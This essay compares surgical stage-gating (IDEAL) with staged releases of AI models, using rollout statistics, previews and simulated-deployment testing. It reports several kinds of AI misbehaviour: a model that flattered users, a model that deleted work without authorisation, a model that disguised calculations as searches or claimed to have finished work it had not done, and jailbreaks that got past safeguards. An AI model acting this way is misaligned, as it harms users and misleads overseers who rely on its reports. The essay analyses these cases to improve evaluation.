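# Stage-gating in surgery and the release of general-purpose AI: what transfers and what does not

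## How a new operation is introduced in stages, and how an AI model is released

Stage-gating means introducing something new in steps, with a question that its developers must answer before they widen its use. The law requires drug makers to work this way. Surgeons have had a voluntary scheme since 2009, called IDEAL after its five stages: Idea, Development, Exploration, Assessment and Long-term study. Under IDEAL, surgeons first perform a new operation on one patient or a handful, then on a few tens, then commonly on more than a hundred in several hospitals. They then compare it with the existing treatment in a trial, and continue recording results for as long as the operation is in use.

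Companies also release general-purpose AI systems, which are built for many kinds of task, in steps, but the steps are fewer and much faster than in surgery. In 2026 one company took a new class of model from a closed preview with selected partners to open sale in about two months, and an AI system can reach hundreds of millions of people within days. Whether surgery's steps would help with AI depends on what each step does for surgeons and how often surgeons take it.

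### Why surgery needed its own scheme

An operation is less standardised than a tablet, which is the same whoever prescribes it. *Practical guide to the Idea, Development and Exploration stages* (Pennell, Hirst and colleagues, 2016) lists four things that make a new operation hard to evaluate: the technique keeps changing, surgeons get better with practice (the learning curve), the quality of the work varies, and patients and clinicians tend to have strong preferences about treatment. The result also depends on the surgical team and the hospital, as the Royal College of Surgeons of England's *Surgical Innovation, New Techniques and Technologies* (2019) points out.

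These difficulties make a trial hard to time. In a randomised trial, chance decides which treatment each patient receives. If researchers run one early, they compare the standard treatment with a technique that its inventors are about to change and surgeons are still learning. If they wait, surgeons make up their minds, and few will then leave the choice to chance. Randomisation needs genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better, which trialists call equipoise, and it can vanish before anyone has collected good evidence. Much of IDEAL is an attempt to get an operation into a trial while equipoise lasts.

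Regulators do not usually hold back a new operation. In the United States, no state or federal agency approves new surgical procedures, although federal rules do cover the drugs and devices that surgeons use in them (Darrow, 2017, *Explaining the Absence of Surgical Procedure Regulation*).

IDEAL grew out of meetings at Balliol College, Oxford, between 2007 and 2009. Hirst, Philippou and colleagues (2019) updated it to its current version in *No Surgical Innovation Without Evaluation*, for which they questioned 56 surgeons, trial specialists, ethicists, journal editors, healthcare buyers and people from the device industry. Its authority therefore rests on expert agreement. Hirst and colleagues say that researchers still have to analyse the outcomes and impact of using IDEAL.

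### The five stages

The table combines their text with the IDEAL Collaboration's *2019 Update of the IDEAL Framework*, which summarizes the same revision stage by stage. Development and Exploration are numbered 2a and 2b because the original scheme treated them as two halves of one phase.

| Stage | Question | Patients and operators | Usual study | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
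| 1. Idea | What is the new treatment, and why do patients need it? | One patient or a few, highly selected; one surgeon or a small team | Structured case report | The concept works technically, seems safe and might help |
| 2a. Development | Is the operation stable enough for others to copy? | A few tens of patients; a few surgeons, usually in one hospital | Prospective series with every case in order | The innovators intend no further major changes |
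| 2b. Exploration | Have surgeons settled the questions that could sink a trial? | Commonly over 100 patients; many surgeons in several hospitals | Multi-centre cohort or small feasibility trial | Agreement on the operation, the patients, the comparison and the main outcome |
| 3. Assessment | How does the operation compare with current practice? | Many patients and surgeons in several hospitals | Randomised trial where feasible | Valid evidence of relative effectiveness, and a list of what needs watching |
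| 4. Long-term study | Do rare or late harms appear, or does use drift? | All eligible patients and surgeons | Registry | None: monitoring continues |

The 2019 update added a "Pre-IDEAL" step of simulation, bench tests, and cadaver and animal studies before the first operation on a patient. Its rule is that innovators should first carry out any feasible study likely to reveal a predictable risk.

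Stage 1 involves few patients as a precaution, because nobody yet knows how the operation will turn out in a living person. The surgeon should describe the procedure in enough detail for an equally skilled surgeon to repeat it, and should report every adverse event and any patients who refused the operation or were excluded. Hirst and colleagues want surgeons to register all first-in-human operations, especially failures, so that other teams do not repeat harmful mistakes, but they concede that fear of lawsuits may keep surgeons from doing so. No numerical threshold separates stage 1 from stage 2a, so the decision to move on is a matter of judgement.

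The operation changes most in Stage 2a, and surgeons following the scheme are expected to report the changes openly. Hirst and colleagues give the example of a series of robotic oesophagectomies, operations to remove the gullet with robot-held instruments. *The IDEAL prospective development study format for reporting surgical innovations* (Diez del Val, Loureiro and McCulloch, 2015) describes how a team of two surgeons attempted their first robotic case in December 2009 and then carried out 55 more oesophagectomies, 34 with the robot and 21 without. For each patient in turn, they reported blood loss, robotic operating time, the number of lymph nodes removed, length of stay and complications. They also explained why they had turned some patients down for robotic surgery.

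They also made seven deliberate changes of technique, and recorded when and why. The number of lymph nodes removed rose markedly after two of these changes, a more formal dissection in the centre of the chest and the clipping of a large lymph vessel. Other outcomes showed no obvious trend. The robot made it easier to rejoin the gut inside the chest but gave no advantage in removing the nodes there, because the surgeon loses the sense of touch. An average over the whole series would have combined up to eight versions of the operation and hidden most of this.

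A few tens of cases still give only a rough idea of how often things go wrong. Lozanovski, Bellaio and colleagues (2026), in *First series of da Vinci single-port robotic-assisted cervical oesophagectomy*, report 20 patients who had a newer robotic version of the operation, done through the neck, at a hospital in Mainz. Two died in hospital, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true death rate of about 1 to 32 per cent. Ten deaths in 100 would narrow it to roughly 5 to 18. Stage 2b is larger for this reason, and because more surgeons, in more places, now take up the operation and disagree about who should have it. The stage is therefore partly meant to help them reach consensus. Surgeons also use it to measure how long newcomers take to become competent, which decides who may operate in the trial.

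Stage 2b sometimes shows that the obvious trial is impossible. Hirst and colleagues describe a study in 20 centres of treatments for fibroids, benign growths of the womb, in which patients chose between removal of the womb, removal of the growths, and destruction of the growths with focused ultrasound. Complications and early recovery differed so much that nobody could claim to be unsure which treatment did better on them. Quality of life at six months was so similar that a trial would have needed an enormous number of patients to find a difference. But it was still unclear how often the fibroids came back, and a trial could test that.

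The stage 3 trial should start soon after the operation is stable and before surgeons use it widely. It normally compares the operation with the best usual care, and occasionally with sham surgery. Where randomisation is not possible, IDEAL allows weaker designs meant to correct for differences between the patient groups.

By stage 4 the operation is routine care, and the research-ethics rules of the earlier stages no longer apply. Monitoring now relies on a registry, an ongoing record of every case of a given treatment, device or disease and its outcomes. Among other things, the registry should reveal "indication creep", the tendency of surgeons who like an operation to offer it to patients less and less like those in the trial. An indication is the condition and type of patient a treatment is meant for.

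### How weakly the gate holds

IDEAL describes what surgeons should do, but they have to follow it only if a hospital, funder or journal requires it. By October 2017, 552 papers had cited its main publications, yet Hirst and colleagues judged that "international use of IDEAL remains limited".

Surgeons who do use the scheme often have trouble applying it. In *Examining the application of the IDEAL framework*, Richards, Cousins and colleagues (2024) reviewed 48 papers on invasive procedures that reported following IDEAL. Surgeons have to decide in advance which stage an operation has reached, but the papers showed little agreement on how to do this. They used words such as "innovation" and "novel" without defining them, and some described the same procedure as new, modified and established. Twelve papers reported no approval from any ethics or governance body, and five more stated that approval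 was unnecessary or had not been obtained, although IDEAL calls for research-ethics approval both before and during the trial stage. Only two teams described their work as stage 3, and only one paper was a randomised trial. The searches ended in June 2020 and would have missed teams that followed the scheme without naming it in a title or abstract. Even so, these problems arose among surgeons who advertised their use of IDEAL and were presumably among its more willing followers.

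However, in an overlapping sample of 104 studies published up to 2023, *Identifying and reporting modifications to surgical innovation* (Olivier, Elliott and colleagues, 2025) found that most kept close to the numbers of patients, centres and surgeons expected at each stage. But one "stage 1" study had 37 patients, and another team counted its first three patients as stage 2a and the next 15 as stage 2b. The Mainz surgeons also labelled their 20 cases "2a/2b", though a single team did them all in one hospital. They needed no formal ethics approval under the state's hospital law and their ethics committee's guidance.

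Some of this untidiness comes from the way operations are developed. Development is "often cyclical rather than strictly sequential", according to *Concise stakeholder-informed tool for reporting modifications to innovative surgical procedures and devices* (2026), which presents a checklist for recording changes to an operation. A team that alters its technique during stage 2b has in effect gone back to 2a, which is hard to show in a scheme of numbered steps.

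Practice looks much worse outside the circle of IDEAL users, at least in weight-loss surgery. Papadia, De Cian and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating uncharted territory in surgical innovation*, reviewed 57 studies of new intestinal operations for obesity, covering more than 10,000 patients. The median gap between the first operation and the first publication was five years, and first reports covered between one and 1,074 patients. Most teams, 47 of the 57, reported approval from an ethics committee, but only six had entered their study in a public trials register when they enrolled patients, and that rate hardly improved after IDEAL appeared in 2009. Papadia and colleagues conclude that these operations go from stage 2a straight into large-scale practice, skipping 2b and 3. They chose the field because it has so much innovation, so it may not be typical. Still, it shows how far an operation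 can spread when its inventors ignore the gate, so any comparison with AI has to consider how surgeons actually practise as well as the table above.

### How a frontier model reaches the public

A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable available at the time. Developers have no shared framework like IDEAL, but by 2026 the path to release had become fairly regular.

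Releasing an AI model starts with training. The developer runs a neural network through a vast quantity of text, code and other data and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the network predicts the material well. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Outsiders learn little about this process. The newsletter article *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and methods of the two models, which Anthropic released in June 2026, as undisclosed. A surgeon's report of a first operation would fail stage 1 if it left out comparable details. The omission matters less for AI in one respect, because the company runs the finished model for everyone and customers don't need to repeat the training.

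A developer's employees commonly use a new model in their own work before customers do, especially to write software. Around the same time, the developer tests the model and often invites outside specialists or government institutes to test it too. The testers want to know how capable the model is, whether it will help with something dangerous such as a cyberattack, and how it behaves when left to work alone. A good test depends on elicitation, which means using better prompts, extra tools or more computing time to bring out the model's full capabilities. The developer uses the results to adjust its safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop the model from giving dangerous help.

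Most of this testing, though it can be extensive, is closer to the bench and cadaver work of Pre-IDEAL than to stage 1, because no member of the public is relying on the answers. *From scanner to scalpel* (2026), which adapts IDEAL to AI for radiology and neurosurgery, similarly points out that a developer may train a medical algorithm on millions of past observations and still have no evidence from live clinical use, so a large number of cases does not show that the algorithm is mature.

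Some models then go through a limited preview. ITPro reported that in April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos model only to selected partners, including Microsoft, Amazon and Cisco. Under this kind of restricted access, the developer limits a system, or its most dangerous abilities, to users it has vetted. *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company said at the time that wider access would depend on whether it could build sufficient safeguards. The article adds that OpenAI has a similar arrangement for its models with strong hacking abilities.

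On 9 June, Anthropic made Fable 5, a model of the same class, generally available, meaning that any customer could use it. Anthropic warned that without safeguards people could misuse its abilities in areas like cybersecurity "to cause serious damage", so a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers queries on some topics instead. Anthropic released Mythos 5, which lacks those filters, to the partners who already had the preview.

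The Mythos preview was a kind of stage gate. It had few users, a question to answer and a condition for going further, all of which Anthropic announced beforehand. But the question was only whether the company could block misuse. Nobody had to show that people would fare better with the new model than with the old, as stage 3 requires for an operation. Anthropic also set the condition and judged for itself when it had met it, much as a surgeon does between stages 1 and 2a. The partners were not a sample of the eventual public, either. A developer who wanted such a sample would need staged exposure, which means opening the system to a small share of its future users first and widening access according to what the developer observes among them.

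Developers continue to update models after general release. By 1 September Fable 5.1 was on general sale, while Mythos 5.1 stayed with vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Those updates had a new version number, but developers also change models without changing their names. Engineers therefore use the term "snapshot" for one fixed version of a model, which may share its public name with others. Some developers publish a model's parameters. Anyone can then run or alter such an open-weight model, and no one can recall it, so any stages its developer plans must come before publication.

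A stage gate is thus several devices working together, and an AI developer could adopt one of them without the rest. In surgery they are:

- limited numbers, so that an early fault harms few people;
- a defined use, meaning a particular operation for a particular indication;
- a stable version, without which the trial tests something that no longer exists;
- evidence before spread, while surgeons are still unsure enough to run a trial;
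- trained operators, with mentoring for those still on the learning curve;
- restricted access, which at first keeps the operation in the hands of its innovators and a few colleagues;
- a body that can refuse, such as an ethics committee or, under approval regulation of the kind that governs drugs, a state agency that can block release on the test results;
- a record of outcomes, kept long enough to catch the rare and the late ones.

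## Limiting the number of people exposed

Starting with a handful of patients limits the damage a serious fault can do, but surgeons will then discover only the common faults. Both effects follow from simple arithmetic that also applies to AI systems, though with much larger numbers.

### What a small first group can reveal

On average, the number of people harmed equals the number exposed multiplied by the rate of harm. If each of n people runs the same independent risk p, the chance that all escape harm is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. So if n people try something and none is harmed, one can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A surgeon who has done 30 operations without a death can rule out a death rate above about 10 per cent, but would need 300 without a death to rule out a rate above about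 1 per cent.

Suppose that a fault in a new AI model seriously harms one user in 100,000 each week, a rate chosen only for illustration. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users.

| People using the model for a week | Expected harms | Chance of at least one harm | Upper limit on the weekly rate if nobody comes to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 1 in 33 |
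| 300,000 | 3 | 95% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 12 million (1% of users) | 120 | Almost 100% | 1 in 4 million |
| 1.2 billion (all users) | 12,000 | Almost 100% | 1 in 400 million |

A test on 100 people would almost certainly miss this fault. The developer would need about 300,000 users to be 95 per cent sure of seeing at least one case. A release to 1 per cent of OpenAI's users would reach 12 million people, more than any surgical trial, so it could detect much rarer harms. However, this fault would injure about 120 of those people in the first week.

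Surgeons can learn enough from a small number of patients because the harms that determine whether they keep using an operation are fairly common. In the Mainz series of robotic operations on the gullet, two of the first 20 patients died. A complication that affected one patient in 100,000 would not stop surgeons from operating, but a harm that rare matters in AI because so many people use the same system.

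The figures in the table also hold only if the developer finds out about every harm. A surgeon knows who the patients are, sees them on the ward and can telephone them a month later. An AI developer mostly sees text, and a user who follows bad advice may never mention what happened. If the developer hears of only one harm in a hundred, it can expect about one report from the 120 injuries in the 1 per cent group, and has a 30 per cent chance of hearing of none. It would then need 30 million users, instead of 300,000, to be 95 per cent sure of at least one report.

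One report would not prove much either, because some users will come to harm whatever model they use. Developers deal with this by running A/B tests, which randomly assign users to the new version or the old one. Suppose the old model harms one user in 100,000 a week and the new one doubles that rate. With 300,000 people in each group, the developer would expect three cases against six, a difference that could easily be luck. With 12 million in each, it would expect 120 against 240, which is too large a difference to be luck. Such tests are easier to run in AI, where a developer can randomise millions of people in a day, than in surgery, where surgeons often struggle to persuade a few hundred patients to leave the choice of operation to chance.

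A large number of users does not make up for a short test. Twelve million people using a model for a week and 230,000 people using it for a year both add up to about 12 million person-weeks, but only the year-long test can reveal a harm that takes months to develop, such as growing emotional dependence on a chatbot.

Limiting the number of users also protects poorly against deliberate misuse, because one malicious user can injure thousands of other people. If one person in a million would use a model to mount an attack, a random 1 per cent of OpenAI's users would include about 12 such people. Who gets access matters more to this risk than how many people do, which is why Anthropic chose the first users of Mythos instead of drawing them at random.

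### Faults that reach everyone at once

A new operation spreads from surgeon to surgeon. If it has a flaw, patients at different hospitals are harmed over months or years, and some surgeons hear of the problem before they adopt the operation. An AI developer gives every user the same model, so any flaw reaches all of them at once.

The illustrative fault would harm about 1,700 people a day at full release. If the developer took four days to notice the problem, agree on the cause and withdraw the model, the fault would harm nearly 7,000 people, compared with about 70 in a 1 per cent release.

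A limited release reduces harm only because developers take time to respond. Suppose it takes 120 cases for anyone to see a pattern, and then four days for people to read the complaints and decide what to do. A full release would produce 120 cases in under two hours, and a 1 per cent release would produce them in a week. If the developer could act as soon as the 120th case came in, both releases would harm the same number of people. But during the four-day delay, a full release does harm a hundred times as fast.

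A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it from everyone within hours. Anthropic did so with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, after a government order that gave it about 90 minutes' notice, as Quartz reported. Nobody can withdraw an operation this way, because surgeons who have learned it keep the skill and patients who have had it cannot return to their earlier condition. Quick withdrawal makes it reasonable for an AI developer to expose more people at first than a surgeon would, at least when the likely harms are mild. But it doesn't help a user who has already acted on bad advice, and it is impossible for an open-weight model.

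### GPT-2: the smallest version first

OpenAI's 2019 release of GPT-2, a text-generating model, was an early and well-known staged release. OpenAI published a version with 124 million parameters in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. It spaced out the releases so that it could look for misuse and other problems before publishing stronger versions. In May it also published sample text from all four versions, so that other researchers could study the model's biases and train people and software to recognise machine-written text. When it released the full model, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

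OpenAI limited the model's ability here but not the number of users. Anyone could download each version as it appeared, and OpenAI could not recall the copies or track how people used them. The rule of three requires a count of the people exposed and a way of seeing who was harmed. OpenAI had neither, so the lack of evidence of misuse was only mildly reassuring. The nine months did give outsiders time to prepare for the full model, more than most later releases have allowed.

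Most leading companies now keep their strongest models on their own servers, where they can limit the number of users and see what those users type. As a result, the term "staged release" has become looser and can mean almost any release that begins with limited access.

### The update that users liked too much

In April 2025 OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on a small number of users, who liked it. OpenAI then released the update to everyone, but withdrew it within days because the model had begun to flatter people. The model also endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

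OpenAI explained how this happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Developers shape a model's manner partly through reinforcement learning, in which a set of reward signals scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresh data. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

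Before release, the update did well in automated tests of ability and behaviour. Safety tests, which could block a launch, dealt mostly with malicious users. Experienced staff also talked to the model at length, and some felt that its behaviour was slightly off, though none specifically reported flattery. The final check was an A/B test, which also gave good results for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used the model. OpenAI gave its users' approval more weight than its testers' unease and released the update. It later said that "this was the wrong call".

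A test on ten times as many users would still have missed the fault, because OpenAI was measuring approval and people tend to approve of being flattered. The larger test would only have measured that approval more precisely. Surgeons would make the same error if they judged an operation by how pleased patients were on the day they went home. IDEAL guards against this by having surgeons agree on the main outcome before the trial starts.

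The full release revealed the problem quickly. OpenAI began it on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday staff could see from users' feedback and their own monitoring that something was wrong, and that night they changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday they started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had fully withdrawn the update about five days after users were first exposed to it, whereas the weight-loss surgeons whom Papadia and colleagues reviewed typically took five years to publish a first report.

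OpenAI then changed its procedure so that problems with a model's behaviour or personality can block a launch even when the metrics look good, and it added tests for flattery. It also promised to give more weight to its testers' impressions and, for some updates, to let interested users try a version early and comment on it. The programmer Simon Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake had been to trust automated tests and A/B results over the staff who had talked to the model.

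### The GPT-5.6 preview

The preview of GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026 looks more like an early surgical stage, because for 13 days only a small, selected group could use the models. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to start this way. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that officials thought the model was as capable as Anthropic's Mythos and wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate. According to Quartz, the plan was to give access to about 20 partners, whom the government approved "customer by customer", in the words of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

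When OpenAI opened the preview on 26 June, it wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it wanted to learn whether the safeguards held back misuse and whether honest users could still get their work done. The second question matters because a security engineer looking for a weakness to repair may type much the same request as a criminal looking for one to exploit.

On 9 July OpenAI opened the models to everyone. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) says that partners and expert organisations helped the company test and strengthen the safeguards during the preview. Comparing the safety reports, or system cards, that OpenAI published at the start and end of the preview offers a partial check on this claim. The later one, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), describes stricter controls on cyberattacks, which blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models.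 It also describes a new option that lets users easily retry blocked legitimate requests on a less capable model. Both features relate to what the preview was meant to examine, although OpenAI presents them as part of a general policy of starting cautiously and adjusting later.

Other measurements barely changed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports that the monitoring system caught 81.6 per cent of the dangerous cybersecurity cases in a test set, compared with 80.6 per cent in the July card. For biology, the figure was 94.8 per cent in both. The forecasts of how often the main model would break OpenAI's content rules were also the same in both cards, so the partners' experience did not affect them.

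Red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weak points, found the most serious faults reported in the July card. Four private organisations started this work on 3 June, more than three weeks before the preview, and continued for over a month. OpenAI let them see its monitoring system's reasoning, which real attackers could not see. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, had similar access. In every round of its tests, it found "universal jailbreaks" for cybersecurity, tricks that get past the safeguards on many different requests, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one reported to it, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. The preview may have been useful mainly because it gave this work more time before public release.

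OpenAI's own staff were already an earlier and better-observed test group. They used the new model for programming while an automated monitor read its work and flagged bad behaviour. The monitoring showed that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its instructions more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, sometimes seriously. In one case, a user had authorised the deletion of three virtual machines (computers simulated in software). When the model could not find them, it deleted work on three others without asking, and some of that work may have been lost. OpenAI judged that such behaviour was still rare and released the model with advice to supervise it on long programming tasks. This small group was informative because the monitor checked what happened in each case, but OpenAI warns that its employees use the model differently from the public.

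The preview partners were not typical users either, since they used the models through OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, and its interface for software developers, not through ChatGPT. Even by watching carefully, they could hardly have found a fault like GPT-4o's flattery, which appeared in personal conversations. After the preview, OpenAI planned to make the models fully available worldwide within 24 hours. That is long enough to notice failing servers, but the GPT-4o problem had taken two or three days to become clear, even with hundreds of millions of people using the service.

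It is also unclear what result would have prolonged the preview. Before it began, Altman told employees that he hoped for a public release a "couple of weeks later", and the release came 13 days after the preview started. That timing is equally consistent with a test that OpenAI passed and with a fixed delay. But the July card records that an internal safety group reviewed a report on the safeguards and made a recommendation before the company judged them good enough for general use.

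OpenAI objected to making such previews routine, arguing that they keep the best tools from the people who need them, including those who defend computer networks. The objection is fair, and it also applies in surgery whenever a trial delays a better operation. People waiting for a new model usually keep using an older one, which may make more mistakes. When OpenAI put a version of GPT-5.6 Sol into everyday ChatGPT in August, it measured about 60 per cent fewer factual errors on three sets of difficult questions than with the model it replaced. Anyone deciding how long a preview should last should weigh the extra errors users would face during the delay against the harm it might prevent, though the harm from those errors over 13 days is probably small.

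### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to test a new model on ordinary conversations without exposing anyone to it. The company takes recent conversations between users and the current model, removes identifying details, deletes the current model's last answer and has the new model write that answer instead.

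The full procedure has five steps, which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set out:

1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations, each cut off just after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Search the answers automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Have another AI model grade the answers for known kinds of misbehaviour, and use the results to forecast how often each will occur after release.
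5. After release, grade real conversations in the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

Surgeons have nothing like this. They can practise on simulators and cadavers, but they can't find out how each of last year's patients would have fared under a different operation. The last step is also valuable because it lets a developer find out how far it can trust its own tests.

Williams and colleagues tried the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from forbidden sexual content to lying about tool use. For the newest model, GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts used in the main analysis before looking at the actual rates. Across the models, the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so if the actual rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7.

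The GPT-5.6 system card gives a lower figure, 1.2, for how faithfully the simulation reproduces a model already in use. OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 itself and compared the simulated rates of forbidden content with the real ones. This check doesn't cover the other ways a forecast for a new model can go wrong. For misaligned behaviour, such as a model claiming to have finished work it had not done, the same check gave 1.5.

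An error of 1.5 can be judged against a simple alternative, which is to assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat this guess on only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and it was no better on the overall measure that the researchers had chosen in advance. It did better on large changes. Among the 11 kinds whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, it was closer than the guess on eight. Among the 13 large changes that both the simulation and OpenAI's usual tests could forecast, the simulation got the direction right for 12 and the usual tests for seven. The usual tests use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. Large changes are the ones that ought to affect a decision about release, so the simulation is more useful than its overall score suggests.

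The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model does sums with its web browser and presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases in 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute the error to differences between their simulation and the live system, and estimate that without these the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They also report that their automated search would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, where it first appeared. But they ran that search after the release, and tested it on only one, fairly common fault.

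Replaying real conversations also helps keep a model from recognising a test, which may change how it behaves, a problem that surgery doesn't have. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell real conversations from tests, it labelled 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of simulated ones as tests. It identified traditional tests almost every time.

The rule of three limits what the method can detect. OpenAI says it cannot expect to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one message in 200,000. A fault at that rate would still occur 6,000 times a week if each of OpenAI's 1.2 billion users sent one message a week. A disaster that happened once in ten million conversations would have only about a 10 per cent chance of turning up in a simulation of one million.

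The sample also excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files, and users who did not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Old conversations cannot show what people will ask once they discover that a new model can do more. The method regenerates only one answer, so it does not follow a user whom the model misleads over several weeks, although the researchers found no clear gain in accuracy when they tried simulating several turns. The most important limitation is that the method counts bad answers but does not show what would have happened to the people who received them, as if a surgeon could observe the operation but not the patient's recovery.

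Outsiders can make similar but less accurate forecasts from public data. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. That is still accurate enough to give an auditor a rough idea of a model's faults without the company's records.

### When tests and users disagree

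In August 2026 OpenAI had to decide what to do when simulated and real users gave different results. It was about to replace the everyday model in ChatGPT with new versions of GPT-5.6. It first ran a test in which software played a person in distress and tried, over a long conversation, to draw the model into harmful answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the August update, shows that the new version of Sol scored 0.901 on self-harm, down from 0.967 for the model it was replacing. The score is the share of answers that keep to OpenAI's rules, so the share that broke them rose from 3.3 to 9.9 per cent, which is too large a change to be put down to chance.

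But when OpenAI tried the new model on real users, it saw no increase in bad answers about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. It went ahead with the release and said it would keep watching and look into the discrepancy.

There are harmless explanations. OpenAI builds the simulated conversations from cases its models handle badly, and says the error rates do not represent ordinary use. Real users may seldom push a model that way. Or the filters around the model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI leaves out of its main content tests, may have stopped some bad answers before users saw them.

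The test on real users may have been too small or too short to show the increase. In its simulation of July's version of Sol, OpenAI had estimated the rate of forbidden answers about mental health at about 0.02 per cent, or one in 5,000. If the old rate were similar and the new model tripled it, 10,000 answers from each model would contain about two bad ones against six, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A million from each would contain about 200 against 600, which would be very unlikely to happen by chance. The test on real users is therefore strong reassurance if OpenAI examined millions of answers, but very little if it examined thousands.

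OpenAI did learn something from GPT-4o. In April 2025 it checked whether users liked the new model, while in August 2026 it looked for the harmful answers themselves. But both times, it released the update after one source of evidence pointed to a problem and a test on real users did not. Either decision might be reasonable on its own, but without a rule set beforehand, a developer can always prefer whichever result favours release.

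### What would make a rollout a gate

A company can release a model to 1 per cent of its users, watch for crashes and then carry on, but this only delays the release to the other 99 per cent. A rollout acts as a gate only if the company checks for something that could lead it to stop the release. The self-harm result suggests checking whether the new model gives people in distress more harmful answers than the old one.

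The outcome measured has to match that question. The developer would have to count harmful answers, with clinicians checking a sample, and ideally follow some consenting users to learn how they were weeks later. Ratings and hours of use would not be suitable measures, as the GPT-4o case showed. The test users would also have to resemble the eventual users, which for ChatGPT means a random selection that includes people on free accounts and people who talk to it about their lives. A test with twenty companies using a programming tool could not answer this question, although it might well answer one about the safety of their code.

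The number of users needed is easy to estimate. If about one answer in 5,000 from the old model is harmful, a million answers from the new one should contain about 200 harmful ones if the rate has not changed. The developer could decide in advance to withdraw the new model if the count went above 250. Provided the answers came from many separate conversations, chance alone would almost never push the count that high, while a true increase of half, to about 300, would almost always trigger withdrawal. A hundred thousand people sending ten messages each would produce a million answers. A 1 per cent release would reach 12 million people, more than a hundred times as many, so a developer could start with a much smaller group and widen access in steps, as surgeons do. This would catch common faults while few people are using the model, and leave rare ones to be found in the larger groups.

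The length of a trial is harder to reduce than the number of people in it. A hundred thousand people might send a million messages in a day or two, which is enough to count bad answers but not to see whether anyone has come to depend on the model. To detect harms like dependence, the developer has to keep a comparison group on the old version for months, and companies now replace their models so quickly that the old version may not last that long.

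The developer must also set the limit of 250 before the results come in. Medical researchers routinely fix such stopping rules at the start of a trial, because people who have worked for months on a treatment are badly placed to judge an ambiguous result. The same is true of people who have built a model and announced a launch date. If the developer publishes its limit before the rollout and the count afterwards, outsiders can see whether it kept to the rule.

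## Judging a system that has no defined use

A developer that plans to withdraw a model after 250 harmful answers must first decide which answers are harmful, and that depends on who asked and why. Surgeons settle such questions by naming an indication, the condition a procedure is meant to treat. A general-purpose AI system has no indication, so its developer needs another way to decide what to test.

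### What an indication settles

Before a trial, surgeons must agree on the patients, the comparison and the main outcome, all of which follow from the indication. In the study of fibroid treatments, every patient had fibroids, so the obvious comparison was with other fibroid treatments, and it made sense to measure how often the fibroids came back. Even so, Hirst and colleagues say that disputes over the details of patient selection often prevent surgeons from agreeing on a trial.

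The indication also gives surgeons a baseline for noticing indication creep. A risk of death that is acceptable when removing a cancerous gullet would be unacceptable when treating heartburn, even if the operation were identical. If a registry shows that surgeons are now operating on healthier or frailer patients than those in the trial, the trial's result may not apply to them.

Now suppose that someone uses a chatbot in a single week for a tax return, a broken computer program, grief and chest pain.

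| Request | Who might send it | What they might do otherwise | A good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a tax return | A student with a summer job, or the owner of a company | Pay an accountant, or guess | The right amount of tax |
| Repair of a program | A beginner, or a bank's software engineer | Ask a colleague, or search for an hour | Code that works and is secure |
| Comfort after a death | Anyone bereaved, including people at risk of suicide | Talk to a friend, a counsellor or nobody | The person is coping some months later |
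| Advice on chest pain | An anxious 20-year-old, or someone having a heart attack | Call an ambulance, or wait | Fast treatment for those who need it |

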